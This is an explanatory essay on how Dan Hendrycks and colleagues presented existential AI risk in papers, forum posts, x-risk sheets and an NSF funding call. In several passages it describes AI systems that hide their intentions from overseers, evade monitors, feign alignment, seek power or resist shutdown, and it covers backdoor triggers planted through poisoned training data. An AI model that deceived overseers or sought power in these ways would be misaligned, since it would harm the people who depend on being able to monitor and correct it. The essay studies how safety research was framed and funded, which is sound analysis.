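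## Whether existential risk stayed visible in papers and funding calls

Hendrycks hoped to bring many more machine learning researchers into safety work, and in 2021 he and his coauthors approached them without discussing existential risk openly. He and his colleagues then raised the subject elsewhere, including in forum posts, x-risk sheets and a survey for general readers. Some later papers and a large government funding call repeated the technical vocabulary but not always the reasons behind it.

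### One list of problems for two audiences

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and the fifth post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series cover many of the same problems. Woodside and Hendrycks explained in the post that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" if it had dealt fully with existential risk. They went over the problems again for forum readers and gave the reasons that mattered most to them.

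Trojans, which the 2021 paper calls backdoors, are a good example. The paper describes a face recognition system that controls a building's door and that an attacker has trained to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Developers take much of their training data from the internet, so an attacker may need to upload only a few doctored images or pieces of code. A single compromised model can then pass the backdoor on to systems that others build from it. Any company that buys AI models therefore has reason to want research on backdoors.

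In the post, Woodside and Hendrycks presented the same research as a way to start work on treacherous turns. A misaligned AI system could hide its intentions from its overseers, and researchers who learn to find planted behaviour might also learn to find behaviour that nobody planted. They cautioned that trojans at the time mostly made a classifier give the wrong label, while a real treacherous turn could be far more complex, and a model might conceal it quite differently. A researcher who knows only the jewellery example has no reason to consider these limitations, and could spend years perfecting detectors for planted triggers without asking whether they would find anything else.

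The two texts differ even more on power seeking. The 2021 paper covers it mainly in one sentence, which lists power seeking and self-preservation as unintended goals that researchers could try to detect and reduce. The post has a section on it, in which Woodside and Hendrycks argued that power helps an agent achieve most goals and that misaligned models seeking it could permanently disempower humanity. They also wanted power spread among several agents, so that one failure would not be an existential catastrophe.

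Hendrycks and his coauthors hinted at existential risk in the 2021 paper. They described digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was running, and cars that Volkswagen had designed to evade emissions monitors. They also wrote that an advanced model might become deceptive because deception helps it win human approval. Someone who already worried about treacherous turns would recognise the idea, but other readers would probably see an ordinary testing problem. The disasters in the paper's introduction also come from ordinary engineering, and include the Chernobyl meltdown and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Unlike an existential catastrophe, these were accidents that engineers could learn from.

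The ML Safety Newsletter took a similar approach. Its writer told forum readers it should be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The third issue mostly reports results that specialists could use whatever they thought about the future, such as a way to make image classifiers more reliable by mixing fractals into their training images. But it also puts a paper on trojans under the heading "Studying Malicious, Secret Turns through Trojans" and describes power seeking as a failure that will become more concerning with advanced AI. The newsletter used technical wording to gain readers, and later announced the 2022 prizes for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk.

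### Papers that carry an x-risk sheet

With an x-risk sheet, researchers could write a technical paper and explain at the end how it related to existential risk. At least five papers besides Hendrycks and Mazeika's own guide include one: *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), *Representation Engineering* (2023) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

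| Paper | Date | Main danger named on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* | June 2022 | Bad political decisions that lead to large-scale conflict |
| *How Would The Viewer Feel?* | October 2022 | Powerful systems that maximise a poor substitute for human wellbeing |
| *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* | June 2023 | Deceptive or mistaken systems whose answers people cannot check |
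| *Representation Engineering* | October 2023 | Rogue AI that pretends to be aligned |
| *The WMDP Benchmark* | March 2024 | People who use language models for biological weapons or cyberattacks |

At least five papers have included the form, and other researchers may have used it since March 2024. Hendrycks coauthored four of the five, and only the one on consistency checks seems to come from outside his group. The known examples therefore give little sign that the form spread far beyond the people who invented it. In Hendrycks's four papers, the form is in the supplementary material, where a reader who wants only the method and results may never see it.

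The critic on LessWrong found the forecasting sheet too abstract and quoted its general claim that better forecasts would help political leaders, but the rest of the sheet is more candid. The researchers had collected 6,707 questions from forecasting platforms and tested whether language models could answer them with the help of news articles. They ticked the box for general goals because their work helps research on prediction. Under red teaming, they quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence". They called the relation between forecasting and general capabilities unclear, and they recommended that safety researchers stop working on the problem if capabilities externalities turned out to be hard to avoid.

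The researchers also explained why forecasting may be a poor tool for existential risk. Forecasters have shown that they can refine probabilities between about 5 and 95 per cent, but noticing a danger that nobody has thought to ask about is often more useful for reducing risk. Tournaments also can't show who is good at judging very small probabilities. If each of the dataset's 3,722 resolved questions concerned an event with a true chance of 0.1 per cent, only about four of the events would happen, which is hardly enough to tell whether 0.1 per cent was a better forecast than 0.2 per cent. Human extinction could not appear among the resolved questions, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

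The researchers also feared that good forecasts could make leaders less careful. A leader might treat a 3 per cent chance as no chance, or put off a decision until a more reliable forecast arrived. These objections are stronger than the critic's. The researchers put them on their own sheet, which is some evidence that the form can get people to think about the weaknesses of their work. But they left the rule for stopping vague, without saying how large a capabilities externality would have to be or who would measure it.

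*How Would The Viewer Feel?* tested how well video models could predict which of 27 emotions people reported feeling when they watched short videos. The researchers hoped that such predictions would give AI systems better goals than watch time or clicks. In response to the sheet's question about a sudden, large-scale loss of life, they instead described powerful systems gradually eroding wellbeing by maximising the wrong thing, a substitution the sheet allows. A permanent loss of wellbeing of that kind could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but the researchers did not explain why people would be unable to reverse it.

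On the sheet for predicting emotions from video, the researchers ticked the box for human unreliability because people don't always report their feelings accurately. Hendrycks and Mazeika had left that box empty on the sheet for the text adventure games, although people had labelled the data there too. This makes the boxes on different sheets hard to compare, even when some of the same people fill them in. The researchers admitted that predicting emotions might improve video understanding in general. They thought researchers could probably avoid this, for instance by collecting more emotional responses instead of building better video models, and considered broad capability gains highly unlikely.

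Researchers can sometimes find errors in a model's answers without knowing the right ones. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a law will pass and a 60 per cent chance that it won't, at least one of the numbers is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes such tests for tasks on which people cannot verify the answers. On the paper's sheet, the researchers wrote that their work reduces existential risk only by detecting unsafe systems, and they refused to endorse any way of building safe ones. They suggested that requiring systems to pass advanced versions of the tests could favour safer systems over more dangerous ones "at a given level of capability". Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same baseline in their criterion, which shows that the researchers understood the reasoning behind the sheet and did not merely fill it in.

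**Representation engineering.** *Representation Engineering* claims much more in its sheet. The method involves reading a model's internal activity for signs of concepts such as honesty, then adjusting that activity to change what the model does. The paper claims that this directly reduces the existential risk from rogue AI, especially from systems that pretend to be aligned until they are powerful enough to pursue their real goals. The researchers showed that they could influence whether a model lies, which is far short of preventing it from lying. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues later used internal adjustments of this kind on two small models, the models became more honest but still lied in some cases.

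The answer on red teaming is better. The researchers worried that their work might make people less concerned about deceptive AI, and that companies or countries might then race harder. No capability test would detect this effect, since it depends on what people conclude from the research. The researchers were also frank about the limits of the whole approach. They ended the sheet by asking for more attention to competition and other collective problems, where they thought the field had made less progress.

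*The WMDP Benchmark* tests whether models have hazardous knowledge and whether developers can remove it by "unlearning", which means training a model to lose particular information. According to the paper's x-risk sheet, this would leave fewer people able to attack critical infrastructure or engineer a pandemic, which might cause civilisation to collapse. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggested in 2021 that researchers teach models to forget dangerous abilities. They warned that it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or only hidden, and that question still applies to a model that scores well after unlearning.

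The 2022 sheets describe less direct dangers than the later ones. Better forecasts save lives only if they reach a political leader, change a decision and prevent a war. In the 2024 sheet, a person with bad intentions asks a language model for help and does not get it. Part of the difference comes from the choice of topics, since any paper on biological weapons will describe a more direct route to mass death than a paper on emotions in videos. A more direct route is also easier to check. An outsider can test whether a model still answers dangerous questions, though it is harder to find out whether withholding the answers would stop a determined attacker.

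### The National Science Foundation's call

On 27 February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call offering $20 million for safety research in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked charitable funders. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year for two years, each worth up to $1.5 million.

Whoever drafted the call had very probably read *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The call and the paper's abstract open with the same three points, in the same order and nearly the same words: AI systems are growing rapidly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. Both texts also use the unusual term "pointwise" for testing a system on particular cases, and both explain that such tests give limited assurance.

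The NSF programme description does not mention existential risk, and its examples of high-stakes settings are healthcare, criminal justice, autonomous systems and finance. But parts of it would suit a researcher who worried about treacherous turns. NSF wanted methods for monitoring "unknown unknowns" and for inspecting the internal logic of models to find behaviour that other tests would miss. It also wanted developers to prevent systems from competently pursuing unintended objectives. Researchers could propose such projects whether or not they believed in existential risk, and those who did could leave it out of their proposals.

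NSF ruled out proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance metrics, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on LessWrong, said this explicitly excluded research with high capabilities externalities. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the clause excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On that reading, it would not clearly exclude work that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or a tool for understanding models that helped capabilities more than safety.

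The commenter is right about the wording. The clause covers only where a safety gain comes from, while the criterion also covers how much the work adds to general capabilities. The invented classifiers from earlier show the difference. On their trendline, each extra point of accuracy brings half a point of AUROC, which measures anomaly detection. If "primarily" means more than half, NSF would judge the projects as follows.

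| Project (all numbers invented) | Gain in accuracy | AUROC gain due to accuracy | AUROC gain beyond that | In scope for NSF | Adds no general capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 10 | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| Better anomaly score | 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| New training method | 6 | 3 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Larger network with a slightly better anomaly score | 10 | 5 | 2 | No | No |
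| Much larger network with a much better anomaly score | 20 | 10 | 11 | Yes | No |

The much larger network adds more to general capabilities than any other project, but it falls within NSF's scope because slightly more than half of its safety gain comes from something other than accuracy. The larger network with a slightly better anomaly score falls outside the scope, even though it lies above the trendline and so improves the safety-capabilities balance. NSF's clause therefore matches neither form of the criterion, but it keeps the central idea that a safety gain matters little if better general performance would have produced it anyway, and it made that idea a condition for federal funding.

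NSF also had no systematic way to find out about externalities. Applicants had to describe their system's components, the rationale for their safety plan, the plan itself and how they would validate it. NSF returned proposals without review if any of these sections was missing. None of the four had to cover the project's effect on general capabilities, so reviewers had to work it out themselves. NSF could easily have required a section on this effect. Applicants could have raised it under "Broader Impacts", which every NSF proposal must discuss, but the NeurIPS statements suggest that researchers would have used that section to describe a gain in efficiency as a benefit.

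NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, perhaps because it funds cybersecurity separately. This could make work on adversarial robustness for images ineligible, even though Woodside and Hendrycks considered that work relevant to existential risk and it easily passes their test.

Applicants also had to define safety precisely and validate their methods in simulations, prototypes or real systems. For the larger grants, they had to experiment on a real system. These requirements are a sensible way to avoid vague promises, but they favour research on dangers that current systems can exhibit. A researcher studying how a far more capable model might deceive its overseers has no such model to experiment on and would need a convincing substitute.

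Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the proposals and the anonymised reviews, but NSF alone ran the review and chose the winners. Funders who cared about existential risk therefore helped shape and pay for a programme whose reviewers were not instructed to consider that risk. When NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, it presented them as support for "user safety" and mentioned generative AI, which it had not named in the programme description.

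The money was still substantial. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement cited an estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on AI safety in 2020. NSF's $10 million a year would have been 20% to 100% of that. The field had grown by 2023, so NSF's share of current spending was smaller. A call that opened with human extinction, though, might well have failed during the year of negotiation that the announcement describes.

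### Open talk of extinction in 2023

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) four months after the NSF call. Unlike the 2021 examples of jewellery and a face recognition system, the paper openly discusses human extinction and a permanent dystopia. It divides the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents caused by careless organisations, and rogue AIs that people cannot control.

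The obvious explanation is that the public debate had changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft's chatbot Sydney alarmed many people the following February. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published it. By June, a researcher who wrote about extinction could cite some of the most respected people in the field who shared the concern.

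Hendrycks and Mazeika published the x-risk sheet in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The sheets on forecasting and wellbeing and the prizes for analyses of existential risk also came before ChatGPT. Hendrycks and his colleagues had therefore begun to write openly about existential risk in academic papers while this was still unusual. ChatGPT and the public statements may better explain why they could later put the subject at the front of a paper instead of at the back.

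The 2021 paper and the 2023 survey also had different audiences. The first set out a research agenda for specialists, while the second introduced the risks to anyone who wanted to understand them. Woodside and Hendrycks were just as frank on the forums in 2022. Quite possibly, their willingness to discuss extinction hardly changed, and they simply wrote for more people who wanted to hear about it.

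Progress in AI had also changed the research. Many people had once worried that a machine told to cure cancer might give people the disease to get more experimental subjects, because it would not understand what they valued. According to the sheet for *Representation Engineering*, models came to follow instructions fairly well, and many researchers then worried more that a model might only pretend to share people's values. By 2023 researchers could also study lying in real language models, so a paper on such experiments can discuss deceptive AI as part of its subject, with less need for a separate argument about the distant future.

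Institutions did not all change at the same speed. NSF, for example, posted its call three months after ChatGPT appeared and still described safety in technical terms. But the negotiations had taken a year, so the negotiators may have settled much of the approach before ChatGPT. One reader of the LessWrong announcement thought that Sydney and the NSF money together showed that AI safety was close to becoming respectable among intellectuals, while another saw very little evidence of that.

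Separating these explanations would require comparing papers on the same topics by the same groups before and after each event, and noting where and how they mention existential risk. Five x-risk sheets can't support such a comparison. They also aren't evidence that the sheet caused the change, since four of the papers share an author who would probably have written about existential risk without it.

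### What technical wording gained and lost

The technical wording arguably helped. A better anomaly detector works equally well whether its designer fears extinction or wants to catch faulty parts in a factory. Requiring people to accept a controversial view of the future before joining the field would exclude capable researchers who reject that view, and some of them might come to oppose safety research as a whole. The NSF programme also shows that technical wording could attract public money on a scale that mattered to a small field.

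Hendrycks and his coauthors could even redirect research without giving their deepest reasons. Much work on adversarial robustness dealt with changes to images that people cannot see. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, they asked researchers to study visible and unforeseen attacks as well. They pointed out that someone trying to get malicious software past a detector does not care whether it closely resembles a harmless program. The advice also makes sense to someone who fears that a powerful AI will find errors in its goals, because nobody can specify beforehand what such a system will try. A security researcher could follow it for her own reasons and do nearly the same experiments.

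This works less well for problems with few ordinary uses. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks rated each research area from one to three for how important and how neglected it was.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | How many people they thought were working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | Numerous researchers |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | A large, well-funded community |
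| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | Many researchers |
| Making models averse to power | 3 | 3 | A handful |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | A handful |
| Automated research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | Nobody |

Woodside and Hendrycks gave all six areas the highest rating for importance, but the crowded ones have uses that a company or government agency can easily recognise. A hospital may refuse to rely on a model that its doctors can't understand, so it has reason to pay for transparency. By contrast, Woodside and Hendrycks asked what military would want a model that avoids gaining power. Someone who has never heard the argument about existential risk has little reason to work on building such a model.

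The ratings are two people's judgement, and the pattern could have causes other than wording. Aversion to power depends on methods for agents that make long series of decisions, which were less developed than methods for images. Moral philosophy is hard to automate and score. Honesty is a partial exception that supports the case for technical wording. Woodside and Hendrycks also rated it as highly neglected, but they expected this to change because it would be easy to interest machine learning researchers in "faithful outputs". Three years later, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues had a large benchmark for honesty.

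More palatable wording can also lead people to do different research. Woodside and Hendrycks reported the objection that connecting alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers, and that it would be better to speak of people's preferences about tasks. Such preferences are easier to collect than moral judgements and can be studied without training in philosophy, but training on them also tends to make a model more capable. Changing the wording to put researchers at ease would then turn a project with few expected capabilities externalities into one with many.

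A funder can avoid some of these losses without asking every applicant to discuss extinction. Its staff can choose problems with existential risk in mind, describe them in technical terms and reserve money for those that have no commercial use. Applicants would then only have to explain how they would solve the problem and how their method would affect general capabilities. This division of labour works least well after the grant begins, when researchers make many small choices about what to test and which results to pursue. A student improving a trojan detector will make some of those choices differently if she knows that its purpose is to catch a model that hides its plans.
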